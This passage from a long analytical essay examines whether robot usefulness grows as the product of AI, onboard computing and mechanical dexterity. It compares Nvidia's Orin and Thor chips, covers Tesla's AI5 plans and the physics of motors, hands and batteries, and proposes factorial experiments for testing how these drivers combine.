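Part of the headline gain comes from a change in what Nvidia counts. Orin's figure is for 8-bit numbers, while Thor's is for 4-bit numbers, which take less work to process. In Thor's figure, Nvidia also assumes the chip can skip many values because they are zero. With 8-bit numbers and the same assumption about zeros, Thor reaches 1,035 trillion operations a second, 3.8 times Orin's figure.

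Maheshwari compares the two computers on 11 models and finds a median speedup of 1.7 times. The language model Llama 3.1 8B ran 1.34 times as fast on Thor, almost exactly matching the increase in bandwidth. But two models with 32 billion parameters ran more than 4.6 times as fast, so bandwidth doesn't fully explain the gains. The tests allowed up to eight requests at once, which lets the computer read the parameters once for several requests and makes arithmetic speed more important. A single robot usually has only its own request to process.

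Nvidia's T4000, a lower-power version of Thor, could help show whether computing speed or memory bandwidth limits a robot's policy. Maheshwari lists it with 42 percent fewer operations per second than the full version but the same memory bandwidth. A policy that ran equally fast on both would be limited by memory bandwidth, and its developer could use the T4000 and save up to 60 watts.

Power matters because the chip shares a battery with the motors and turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat inside the robot. Nvidia advertises 3.5 times better energy efficiency for Thor, which is roughly the 7.5-fold headline gain divided by the increase in the power limit. In the GR00T test, Thor produced only about 26 percent more outputs per unit of energy, assuming both computers drew their maximum power.

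Orin's developer kit went on sale in March 2022 and Thor's in August 2025. Between the two releases, headline operations grew about 80 percent a year, the speed of GR00T 34 percent and bandwidth 9 percent. The invented example of Musk's formula assumed that chips improve 40 percent a year and gave a 277-fold gain in usefulness over five years. The gain falls to 79-fold if chips improve at the rate of bandwidth and rises to 974-fold if they improve at the rate of headline operations. The 34 percent figure is the most relevant to a robot, although it comes from one company's test of its own model on two of its own products.

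### How quickly a robot has to react

Whether a faster policy helps depends on how quickly errors grow. A standing humanoid behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is one metre above the ground, a small lean grows to about 2.7 times its size every 0.32 seconds unless the robot corrects it. A delay of 50 milliseconds lets the lean grow by 17 percent, a delay of 250 milliseconds more than doubles it, and a delay of one second makes it 23 times as large.

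Contact can require an even faster response. Suppose a stiff arm's hand hits a table at 10 centimetres a second. At the stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre used earlier, the force reaches 10 newtons after one millisecond and 200 newtons after 20 milliseconds. After a quarter of a second it would in theory reach 2,500 newtons, more than the arm's motors could produce. A large policy can't react in time, so the robot needs a fast joint controller, softer joints or a slower approach.

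Neither problem requires much computing power. The G1 controller sets joint targets 50 times a second, and each calculation takes less than a millisecond, so a chip ten times as fast would cut the robot's reaction time by less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from the sensors, the motors and the interval between updates.

A faster onboard chip should help most with noticing unexpected events. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements at once, so the arm can keep moving while the chip works out the next sequence. But if a cup slips just after the camera takes a picture, the slip won't show up until the next picture, which the policy then needs time to process. The delay can be up to twice the time per decision, or about 130 milliseconds on Orin and 48 on Thor if each GR00T output is one decision. A falling cup drops about 8.5 centimetres during the Orin delay and 1 centimetre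 during the Thor delay, so the faster chip could give the hand a chance to tighten its grip.

A towel lying on a table doesn't move while the robot computes, so slow computation slows the robot down but needn't make it fail. By Amdahl's law, a faster chip then saves only the time the robot spends waiting for computation.

There is little direct evidence that a faster chip raises task success. Nvidia compared Orin and Thor using the same model, but it measured speed rather than task success. Anthropic's decision to pause its simulator between model calls is indirect evidence that long delays cause failures. But those delays came from large language models, and we can't infer from them what a robot would gain by going from 15 decisions a second to 41. One could measure this by running the same policy on the same robot and adding a known delay to its commands.

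### Tesla's AI4, AI5 and AI6

Tesla is planning a much bigger jump in onboard computing than Nvidia made between Orin and Thor. In September 2025, Musk said Tesla's next chip, AI5, would have 8 times the computing power, 9 times the memory and 5 times the bandwidth of the current AI4. Asianet Newsable's *Only Starship's Harder* (2025) reports that he expected AI5 to be 40 times better on some measures.

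By November 2026, Musk was promising that Tesla's AI5 chip would have about 10 times AI4's raw computing power, and up to 50 times its overall performance if Tesla engineers the chip and software together, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw Computing Power*. Part of the 50-fold gain would come from software, so anyone using that figure for chips in Musk's formula would have to leave that software out of the AI factor to avoid counting it twice.

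Tesla's AI5 chip is not yet in volume production. *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Tesla completed tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in April 2026. *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab* (Wang, 2026) says that Samsung had reportedly completed tape-out of its own version by July. Tesla plans volume production for April 2027, at Samsung in Texas and TSMC in Arizona, and will use the first chips in Optimus and its training clusters.

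AI4 began reaching customers' cars in early 2023. If AI5 arrives on schedule with the promised gains, computing will have grown about 70 percent a year and bandwidth about 45 percent, far faster than bandwidth grew from Orin to Thor. Musk also expects two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products at around a tenth of the cost (Lee 2026, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*). These are forecasts from Tesla's chief executive, and no independent tests of the finished chip exist.

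Tesla has already scaled back the memory increase it promised for its AI5 chip. The original plan was 144 GB, nine times AI4's capacity. On 1 October 2026, Musk cut this to 72 GB to secure enough memory for Optimus and lower its cost. The next day he raised it to 96 GB, six times AI4's capacity. *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026) reports a similar cut for the next chip, AI6, from 216 GB to 144 GB.

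Musk expects the cuts to have little effect on Optimus, because bandwidth limits the robot more than memory size does and Tesla has kept the planned bandwidth. This is plausible, because a model that filled 96 GB could make fewer than three passes a second at Thor's bandwidth, too few for most work that requires quick reactions. A model the size of π0.5 would use less than a tenth of the memory. But Tesla can confirm the effect only once the chips are in working robots, and a robot that ran several large models at once might need the memory that was cut.

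The shortage also links training chips to onboard chips, a link that Musk's formula omits. AI servers have begun to use the same low-power memory as robots and phones, and 박 reports that manufacturers prioritize the more profitable server products. More data-centre computing can therefore produce better policies while making the robots that run them harder or more expensive to equip. EconoTimes reports that higher memory and storage prices have already doubled the cost of making AI4.

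Tesla is keeping AI4 in its cars for now, rather than switching to the newer chip, because Musk considers AI4 adequate for "superhuman" driving. His reasoning implies that extra onboard computing can stop being worth its cost once a machine has enough for its job. Optimus may need more because it has many more joints to control, but it could eventually reach that point too.

### Smaller models and remote computing

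Compressing a robot's AI model can provide some of the benefits of a better chip. In December 2026, Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, released Ash, a version of π0.5 that is about 60 percent smaller. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* describes two variants that ran on a robot computer where the original ran out of memory. According to らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026), they take 40 to 50 percent less time per decision, which makes them 1.7 to 2 times as fast. That is about the same speedup as the median model in Nvidia's comparison got from moving to Thor.

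Ash also scored higher than π0.5, because of extra training rather than compression. Barlark reports that one variant succeeded in 30.8 percent of attempts on MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark, compared with 20.5 percent for the original. A full-size π0.5 with further training on simulated data scored 29.9 percent, so the extra training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On another benchmark, the original scored 53.7 percent, and the other variant scored 53.9 percent after compression and some retraining to repair the damage. Further training on variations of the tasks raised that variant's score to 58.1 percent.

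These results show that a much smaller model can do about as well as a large one, at least on simulated tasks. The tests don't measure whether the extra speed helps, because a simulator can wait for each decision. Multiverse Computing also used benchmark results to choose which versions to release, which may inflate the scores. It has not yet compared the models on a physical robot.

On the 8 GB Orin Nano Super, Ash makes about four decisions a second and uses about 5 joules for each, or 20 watts. The computer's memory bandwidth is 102 GB a second, enough to read Ash's 2.9 GB about 35 times a second. Either each decision requires many readings or arithmetic is the main limit, so more bandwidth alone might not help much. At a quarter of a second per decision, Ash could take up to half a second to respond to a slip, by which time a cup that fell from a kitchen counter would be on the floor.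 On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, Ash takes 7.1 seconds per decision, compared with 16.9 for the original.

The speedups from compression and faster chips multiply. If compression makes a policy twice as fast and a new chip doubles its speed again, the robot can make four times as many decisions per second, provided the same factor limits the speed of both the original and compressed models. Neither change improves the individual decisions unless the developer uses the saved time to run a larger model.

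A robot can also send its camera images to a data centre and receive commands back. This avoids the onboard limits on memory, power and heat, and one large chip can serve several robots each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. Robots also benefit from the faster growth in data-centre computing. The disadvantage is delay. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and the wireless link, image compression and any queue at the data centre add more.

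Remote computing can be faster than computing on the robot. If the network takes 50 milliseconds and the remote chip needs 30, the reply arrives after 80 milliseconds, about a third of the time Ash needs on the Orin Nano Super. But remote computing is risky because the delay varies and the connection can fail. A robot has to remain safe even when a reply takes two seconds, so it can't rely on a remote computer for balance.

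The usual division between a slow planner and fast controllers solves part of this problem. A data centre could do the planning while the robot controls its own balance and grip. According to Maheshwari, Thor can also divide its processor into isolated parts, so a large model doesn't take computing time from an urgent controller.

A robot that relies on a remote model for planning can use a better planner without a new onboard chip, as long as its existing controllers can carry out the plan. Remote planning helps less when a cup slips, because the robot has to detect the slip, choose a new grip and move its fingers before the model can respond.

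## How fast motors, hands, touch sensing and batteries improve

A robot can use a planner in a distant data centre, but it has to carry its own motors, hands and battery. These parts determine the third factor in Musk's formula, "electromechanical dexterity". He repeated the three factors at Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, according to 박 (2026), *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*.

Whether dexterity grows exponentially depends on how it is measured. Possible measures include a motor's power per kilogram, the number of joints in a hand, the number of touch sensors in a fingertip and the months before a finger breaks. Power per kilogram can keep growing for a century, but adding joints would stop being useful sooner. Wikipedia's *Humanoid hand* puts the human hand at about 27 degrees of freedom, and a robot hand with 200 would be harder to build and probably no better at holding a cup.

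The most informative measure of hardware progress may be the range of jobs a skilled person can do by teleoperating the robot, since this doesn't depend on the quality of the robot's policy. Nobody seems to have tracked this over many years, so estimates of progress have to start from the individual parts.

### What limits a motor

A motor's torque is proportional to its current, so its heat, which grows with the square of the current, also grows with the square of the torque. In watts,

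heat = (torque / *K*)²

where *K*, the motor constant, depends on the magnets, the copper and the motor's shape. If *K* is 0.1, a motor gives off 25 watts when it holds 0.5 newton-metres and 100 watts when it holds 1. It gives off this heat even when the arm is holding a box still and doing no mechanical work.

Cooling that removes twice as much heat therefore lets a motor sustain only 41 percent more torque. Stronger magnets raise *K* directly, but the iron in a motor saturates at around two tesla, which limits the gain.

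Small motors sustain less torque per kilogram than large ones. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its mass to an eighth, but cuts the torque it can sustain to about an eleventh. The smaller motor has more surface per kilogram to shed heat, but its magnetic forces act at half the distance from the shaft. Finger motors therefore need gears even more than leg motors do.

### Gears

Gears add friction, backlash (play between the teeth) and sensitivity to shock. A tenth of a degree of play at the shoulder lets a hand 60 centimetres away move by a millimetre. Friction makes contact harder to feel. If it takes 3 newton-metres to overcome the friction in an elbow, a push of up to 10 newtons on a hand 30 centimetres away may not move the joint.

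Shock is a problem because the gears have to stop the motor's spinning rotor as well as the arm. For example, a rotor with an inertia of 0.00001 kilogram-metres squared adds 0.1 to the joint's inertia when it drives the joint through a 100-to-1 gear. That is more than the inertia of a two-kilogram forearm 30 centimetres long. With a 10-to-1 gear, the same rotor adds only 0.001.

Harmonic drives, also called strain-wave gears, are common in robot arms. The motor turns an oval plug, which presses a thin, flexible steel cup against a rigid toothed ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, a full turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, a ratio of 100 to 1. The drive is compact and has almost no backlash, but the cup bends with every turn, which causes friction and fatigue. A hard knock can also damage it.

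Planetary gears, in which small rigid gears circle a central one, are cheaper, tougher and more efficient. But they have more backlash and usually need several stages to reach a high gear ratio. Planetary roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Many threads share the load, so these screws suit heavily loaded joints such as knees, but they require very precise manufacturing.

Low-ratio drives combine a wide, strong motor with a gear ratio of around 10 to 1 or less. The joint yields when something pushes it, and the motor current gives a fair estimate of the contact force. These drives need a bigger motor because getting ten times the torque from the same motor would produce 100 times the heat.

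Each type therefore improves one property at the expense of another, so it is hard to define a single growth rate for "actuators". The consultancy Roland Berger expects a move to disc-shaped motors and cycloidal gears, and estimates that both technologies need one to three more years to mature. Cycloidal gears, in which a disc rolls inside a ring of pins, generally tolerate shocks better than harmonic drives.

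### Why the hand is hardest

According to McKinsey, Tesla's Optimus has 28 joint actuators in its body and 50 more in its latest hands, so nearly two-thirds are in or near the hands. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* lists the hands among the problems on Tesla's production lines. Lambert reports that the finished hands also break.

A robot hand's motors can sit in the fingers or in the forearm. Finger motors drive the joints directly, but they have to be tiny, and a closed hand traps their heat. Forearm motors can be larger and pull the fingers with tendons, as human muscles do. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* reports that the household robot NEO uses forearm motors and that Tesla recently moved Optimus's hand motors there.

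Tendons have their own friction problem. If a tendon bends around guides through a total angle θ, in radians, and the friction coefficient is μ, then

pull at the finger = pull at the motor × *e*^(−μθ)

If a tendon bends through half a turn in total with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a pull of 100 newtons at the motor delivers 73 newtons to the finger. If an object pushes the finger back, friction works the other way, and the same pull at the motor can resist up to 137 newtons. Readings from the motor alone therefore show only roughly how hard the hand is gripping. Tendons also stretch and wear.

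Each added actuator is another part that can fail. If each has a 1 percent chance of breaking in a given month, a hand with 11 actuators has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failing that month, and a hand with 22 has about a 20 percent chance. For this reason, some designers use fewer motors than joints. *Part II*, a chapter on hands in an online survey, describes the CATCH-919 hand, in which 9 actuators move 19 degrees of freedom and produce 33 stable grasps.

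Published degree-of-freedom counts are hard to compare because some makers count every joint and others only the powered ones. *DexRobot Showcases Humanoid Dexterous Hand With 22 Degrees of Freedom* explains that motors drive only 18 of the 22. Measures of strength also differ, with Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* giving the force at a fingertip and the comparison site Humanoid.Guide listing strength in kilograms. The site gives prices for two hands, $60,000 in *DEX-EE* and $16,750 in *XHAND 1 PRO*, but marks the second entry as unverified.

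| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Force or load | Touch sensing | Tested lifetime | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 27 | tens of newtons per fingertip | about 17,000 receptors | decades, with healing | – |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | 4 kg | yes | – | – |
| Shadow DEX-EE (three fingers) | 12 | 5 kg | yes | – | $60,000 |
| RobotEra XHAND 1 Pro | 12 powered | 25 kg | yes | – | $16,750 |
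| Tesla Optimus (2024) | 22 | – | – | – | – |
| DexHand021 Pro | 22 (18 powered) | – | over 400 sensors | – | – |
| SharpaWave (2026) | 22 | – | over 1,000 points per fingertip | – | – |
| 1X NEO (2026) | 25 | – | sensors in the skin | – | – |
| Honda | 16 powered | 50 N per fingertip | 288 channels, plus force sensors | 450,000 cycles | – |

A hand with more degrees of freedom doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. Honda shows its hand, which has 16 powered joints, threading a needle and tightening a tiny screw. 1X shows its hand, which has 25, building with Lego and picking coins from a wallet. These demonstrations show that 16 joints are enough for some very fine work, but not which hand is better, because each company chose its own tasks. 박 also points out that precision depends on adjusting force and movement to the object, which extra joints don't provide.

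The joint count can also make progress look faster than it has been. Tesla doubled its hand from 11 degrees of freedom to 22 in 2024, but much of that gain came from catching up with a research hand. Shadow's hand already had 20 powered joints in 2018, when OpenAI trained one to turn a block in its fingers. An increase from 20 to 25 in eight years is less than 3 percent a year.

Touch sensing is improving, but the number of sensors is a poor measure of progress. Roland Berger says a hand needs more than 100 sensors for human-level touch. Several of the hands in the table have far more than that but still can't feel as a person does. SharpaWave uses a tiny camera in each fingertip, so its 1,000 points come from one image rather than 1,000 separate sensors. McKinsey notes that touch sensing has no dominant design and force sensors require slow, careful calibration.

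A hand's lifetime may matter more than either count. Honda's hand completed 450,000 test cycles, including 24,000 in which it lifted five kilograms. A factory robot that grasps something every 10 seconds for 20 hours a day would reach 450,000 grasps in about two months, while a household robot making 1,000 grasps a day would take 15 months. The hand may well last longer than its test, but a hand durable enough for a household can still wear out too soon in a factory.

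### The long-run rates

Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has measured how quickly many technologies improve. For each one, the researchers choose a measure of performance, collect the record values over several decades and fit an exponential curve:

*q* = *q*₀ × *e*^(*kt*)

Here *q* is performance after *t* years and *k* is the improvement rate. Performance doubles every 0.693/*k* years. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published these rates, among others:

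| Technology | Measure | Years covered | Rate (*k*) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Milling machines | power relative to error | 1939–2012 | 3.4% | 20 years |
| Permanent magnets | energy per volume | 1917–2008 | 4.8% | 14 years |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0% | 10 years |
| Camera sensors | sensitivity | 1987–2008 | 15.6% | 4.4 years |
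| Computers | calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 33.0% | 2.1 years |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |

Musk is therefore right that the mechanical parts improve exponentially, at least on these measures, but the rates are very different. Over five years, these rates would make motors 17 percent better, batteries 42 percent better and computers five times as good.

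The motor estimate rests on only 11 data points and ends in 1993, before electric cars and drones created large demand for light, strong motors. It also measures power, while robot joints mostly need torque at low speed. Still, *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) found a similar rate for motors, 2.6 percent a year both per kilogram and per litre.

A second method gives higher estimates. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used US patents granted from 1976 to 2015 to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields. They calculated how often each field's patents lie on citation paths that link earlier inventions to later ones, because fields whose patents do so more often tend to improve faster. The estimates are 8.8 percent a year for electric motors, 13.3 percent for batteries and fuel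 cells, and 42.6 percent for semiconductor devices.

The patent method probably overstates progress in motors and batteries. Triulzi and Magee's patent-based estimates are 7.7 percent a year for motors and 12.1 percent for batteries, both higher than their measured rates. A reasonable range for motors is therefore 3 to 9 percent a year, and even the top of that range is about a quarter of the measured rate for computers.

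Koh and Magee suggest that energy technology improves much more slowly than information technology because it is less modular. Engineers can improve parts of an information system separately, while parts that handle energy affect each other through heat, weight and losses. A stronger elbow motor, for example, needs a stronger gear and a better way to shed heat, and it adds weight that the shoulder has to lift. Chip designers can also use a smaller transistor to represent the same number, but a robot's motors must still produce enough force to lift a full-size cup. The age of energy technology doesn't explain the difference well, because most of Koh and Magee's measures showed no sign of levelling off after a century.

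The invented example of Musk's formula assumed that dexterity improves 10 percent a year. If it instead improves at the rate measured for motors, the five-year gain under the product formula falls only from 277 times to about 201 times, but under the strict weakest-link rule it falls from 61 percent to 17 percent. Slow progress in motors is therefore a serious problem only if the drivers don't multiply.

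### Falling prices

Prices can fall much faster than performance improves. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, compared with 10 to 15 percent for computing and 5 to 10 percent for the battery. This means the actuators in a typical robot cost between $12,000 and $90,000. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, by evidenceengineering, relies on data from a patent-search company and puts the cost at $500 to $2,000 per joint.

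Roland Berger projects that the actuators in a full-size humanoid's body will cost about $4,000 in 2035 and its hands $1,400. It says the cost of the most critical parts, including actuators, must fall by 50 to 90 percent. Such targets are often judged by the learning curve, or Wright's law, which holds that each doubling of total production cuts cost by a fixed percentage, about 20 percent for lithium-ion battery cells. If actuators followed the same rate, halving their cost would require total production to reach about 9 times the total to date, and a 90 percent cut would require almost 1,300 times.

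That much growth is possible for parts that hardly anyone makes yet, such as dexterous hands. It is harder for ordinary motors, bearings and power electronics, which the car industry already makes in enormous numbers. That volume has also made them cheap, so their prices have less room to fall. Volume alone may not lower costs enough, either. Singh and colleagues also cite a study of American military production in the Second World War, in which growing experience explained only about half of the fall in costs and a general trend over time explained the rest.

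Frequent redesigns also slow learning. Lambert reports that Tesla has installed most of an Optimus line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk expects production to take at least a year to reach that rate because parts of the design are still changing. Figure lowers costs more simply, by reusing actuator designs. According to evidenceengineering, one of its patent filings covers 42 actuators with seven basic designs, which lets the company share tools and buy parts in bulk but doesn't make any joint stronger.

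Chinese suppliers have already cut prices substantially. Unitree sells its G1 for $16,000 and its smaller R1 for $5,900. A single XHAND 1 Pro hand costs more than an entire G1. Chinese gears sell for about 30 percent less than imports, though according to evidenceengineering they are still less precise and durable than Japanese ones in heavy industrial use. Japan makes about 60 percent of precision harmonic drives and China 19 percent. New gear factories take two to three years to build up, and McKinsey expects possible shortages of harmonic drives, roller screws and force sensors.

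Magnets are another supply risk. China controls about 69 percent of rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing, according to McKinsey. In 2025, Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets were limiting Optimus production. Some motors use no rare earths, and makers of air conditioners hold many of the patents on them. These motors generally produce less torque per kilogram, so a magnet shortage could make robots weaker as well as more expensive.

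Price and durability determine what a hand costs to use. If a robot works 20 hours a day and needs two new XHANDs every six months, the hands alone cost about $9 an hour. Roland Berger expects a humanoid's whole operating cost to fall to about $2 an hour. If the hands fell to its projected price of $1,400, replacing them as often would cost about 40 cents an hour. A fragile hand could therefore become acceptable if it were cheap and easy to replace.

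### Hours of work per charge

Batteries show the same split between price and performance. AVEVA's *How are batteries improving so quickly?* (2026) reports that the average price of a battery pack fell about 16 percent a year, from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108. This decline hardly matters for humanoids because they need so little storage. At car-battery prices, two kilowatt-hours would cost about $216. McKinsey's estimates imply at least $1,500 for a typical humanoid's battery module, so most of that cost probably comes from small-scale production, electronics and packaging.

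Weight matters more. Ten kilograms of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram store 2,000 watt-hours. A humanoid that draws 500 watts on average can work for four hours on that charge, within Roland Berger's range of two to eight hours for current robots. To work for 16 hours, it would need 40 kilograms of batteries, more than half the weight of a typical full-size humanoid.

Roland Berger gives 16 hours of runtime as the industry's target for 2028, ideally without extra weight. The best current figure is eight hours, so battery energy per kilogram would have to double in two years. At the long-run rate of improvement, doubling would take ten years. Robots can therefore meet the target only if they use much less power or carry heavier batteries.

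Chips and motors share this energy. Nvidia's Thor draws up to 130 watts, about a quarter of the 500 watts in the example. With a 60-watt computer instead, the robot could work for about 40 minutes longer. Low-ratio drives reduce friction but can waste more energy when the robot stands still under load. STMicroelectronics calls energy "the binding constraint" in *Humanoid robots*, though it sells power-saving chips.

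For factory work, that description seems too strong. A robot that works for four hours and charges for one can work about 19 hours a day, and swapping the battery would take only minutes. Frequent fast charging shortens the battery's life, which adds to the cost. Limited energy is a bigger obstacle when a robot must work far from a charger or carry heavy loads for a long time.

### What happens when money arrives

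Long-run rates of improvement may be a poor guide to future progress if few people have seriously tried to build good robot hands. 1X says in Dezeen's article that "for seventy years, robotics worked around the hand problem" and that humanoid makers are doing the reverse. McKinsey reports that venture funding for robotics more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, to $40.7 billion a year, and that large car-parts suppliers have begun developing actuators for humanoids. A neglected technology could improve quickly when it first gets funding, even if it later returns to a slower pace.

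Batteries offer some support for the idea that a large market speeds up improvement. Koh and Magee found that the energy batteries store per kilogram grew only 2.8 percent a year from 1884 to 2005, but 7 percent a year from 1970 to 2004. During the later period, portable electronics created a large market for light batteries, and lithium batteries came into use. Even this faster rate was only about a fifth of the rate for computers.

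Comparisons between fields are less encouraging. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, had little to do with how fast the field improved. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found that faster-improving fields have patents that are more recent, cited more often and quicker to build on new work. The link with recency offers some hope for robot hands, where many inventions are recent. These studies also compare steady rates across large fields, so they can't rule out a one-time jump in a small one.

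The table of hands is consistent with a jump in the number of joints and in touch sensing. Tesla doubled the number of joints in its hand in one generation, and several companies now offer hands that only a few laboratories could have bought a decade ago. There are too few comparable figures to tell whether lifetime and force have jumped too, and Tesla and Roland Berger worry most about lifetime.

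The lifetime of a robot hand could improve quickly, because this depends on fixing particular weak points such as tendons, gears and skin. Extending it from one year to five within five years would mean improving it by 38 percent a year, about as fast as computing improves. The next fivefold gain would be much less useful, because the hand might then outlast the rest of the robot.

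## Experiments that could show whether the drivers multiply

Slow progress in motors and hands matters more or less depending on how the drivers combine. Experiments that change one part of a robot at a time could show whether the drivers multiply, which records of past progress can't.

### Why trend lines can't settle the question

In the version of Musk's formula with exponents, the logarithm of usefulness is α times the logarithm of AI, plus β times that of chips, plus γ times that of dexterity. With the growth rates from the invented example (100, 40 and 10 percent a year), it rises every year by

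0.693α + 0.336β + 0.095γ

Suppose researchers find that robots' usefulness has doubled every year, which means its natural logarithm has risen by 0.693 a year. They have one equation with three unknowns. Setting α to 1 and the other two to zero fits, which would mean that AI accounts for all of the progress. Setting β to 2.06 and the other two to zero fits equally well, and so does setting all three to 0.616. Ten more years of data wouldn't help, because each year would give the same equation.

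Formulas that don't multiply the drivers can also fit exponential growth. In a sum of exponentials, the fastest-growing one soon dominates, so the total looks exponential. Under a strict weakest-link rule, usefulness grows exponentially for as long as the weakest driver does.

Research on language models shows how large the resulting error could be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over the same period, developers also used far more computing power every year. The paper cites an argument that correcting for this overlap may cut the estimate about tenfold.

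Robot makers add to the problem by changing several parts at once. Tesla is redesigning Optimus while preparing a new chip for it and training new policies. If the next Optimus completes twice as many tasks, the result alone won't show which change caused it. Playground can't identify the cause of the recent jump in its index either.

### The factorial test

A factorial test tries every combination of old and new versions of two or more parts. Two policies and two hands make four combinations. In an invented example, a laboratory has measured three of them:

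| | Old hand | New hand |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10% | 15% |
| New policy | 20% | ? |

If the effects add, the new policy contributes 10 percentage points and the new hand 5, so the new pair succeeds 25 percent of the time. If success rates multiply, the new policy doubles the rate and the new hand raises it by half, which gives 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30 percent. If odds multiply, the new policy multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2.25 and the new hand multiplies them by about 1.59, which gives odds of about 0.40 to 1, or a success rate of 28 percent.

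The result could also fall outside this range. A rate well above 30 percent would mean the new policy reaches its full value only with the new hand. A rate below 25 percent would suggest that the two improvements partly overlap, for instance because both prevent the same dropped cups.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, each of which the robot either always or never completes. With the old policy and old hand it completes 10. Upgrading only the policy adds 10 tasks, and upgrading only the hand adds 5. If those 15 tasks are all different, the robot completes at least 25 with both upgrades, and any tasks beyond that need both. The average success rate can therefore look additive even if a single weak part decides every task, because the policy may be the weak part in ten tasks and the hand in five others. For this reason, the laboratory should report results task by task.

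Telling 25 percent from 30 percent takes about 600 trials of the new pair, even if the laboratory knows the other three rates exactly. This assumes the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. In practice, the laboratory has to measure all four rates, which takes about 1,800 trials of each combination, or 7,200 in total. At three minutes a trial, one robot would need 15 days of nonstop work. Telling 28 percent from 30 percent takes about 6,500 trials of the new pair, even if the other three rates are known exactly.

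The test needs far fewer trials when the improvements are larger. Suppose the new policy and the new hand each raise the success rate from 10 to 30 percent on their own. Together they should then reach 50 percent if effects add, 62 percent if odds multiply and 90 percent if rates multiply. About ten trials of the two together would distinguish 50 from 90 percent, and about 130 would distinguish 50 from 62, again if the other rates are known. A laboratory would therefore do better to compare this year's policy with one from several years ago than with last month's.

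Nobody can assemble such a test from existing papers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that only 70 state how many trials a success rate is based on. The papers also define success differently, so success rates for what sounds like the same task usually measure different things. Almost all of the experiments use one of four hands, and 35 of the papers use the same one, the Allegro hand.

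### The answer depends on the scale

In the invented example, a result of 28 percent would be more than additive. It would be less than multiplicative when measured in success rates, but exactly multiplicative when measured in odds. Whether the drivers multiply therefore depends on the measure chosen.

The same thing happens with real data. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) presents a policy that controls many combinations of robot arm and hand in simulation, and compares it with one that uses an older kind of neural network. Some of the test combinations were in the training set, and others were new to both policies.

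| | Familiar arm and hand | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 65% | 31% |
| DexFormer 2.0 | 89% | 51% |
| Gain in percentage points | 24 | 20 |
| Gain in success rate | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Gain in odds | 4.4 times | 2.3 times |

The better policy helps slightly more on familiar robots when the gain is measured in percentage points, more on new robots when it is measured as a ratio of success rates, and much more on familiar robots when it is measured in odds. Someone could therefore use the odds to argue that good AI and a well-matched body reinforce each other, or the ratio of success rates to argue the opposite.

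Some evidence favours odds. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) combined 395,092 trials of 44 policies on four simulated benchmarks. In their model, the odds of success are the policy's capability divided by the task's difficulty, so a better policy multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. To test this, they repeatedly hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on other benchmarks. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 points when using the average of the other policies.

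Results from a simulated benchmark run by NVIDIA fit the same pattern. On one set of tasks, the policy π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts, and a later variant, π0-FAST, in 98. On a harder set, π0 succeeded in 16 of 840 attempts, and π0-FAST in 74. The success rate rose by 17 percentage points on the easier tasks and 7 on the harder ones, but the odds of success rose by nearly the same factor, 4.4 on the easier tasks and 5 on the harder ones.

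If a better hand works like an easier task, it should multiply the odds of success by the same factor for every policy. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. Their data include one-armed and two-armed robots, but the tasks change along with the robots. Their model also fits language models less well than it fits other policies. Language models scored 12 points above its predictions on open-ended tasks and 9 points below on long ones, while other policies scored within one point of its predictions. A single number for "AI" therefore leaves out something important about language models.

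A large improvement in the odds of success can also be worth little to a customer, because a robot that already succeeds 90 percent of the time can't complete many more tasks. A good test would report odds, success rates and tasks completed per hour, and state in advance which one the claim is about.

### Policies crossed with hands

*DexSuite* (Houssaini, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a completed factorial test of policies and hands. It trained several kinds of policy to do the same five simulated tasks with a simple two-fingered gripper and with the 16-joint Allegro hand, and ran 150 test episodes for each combination.

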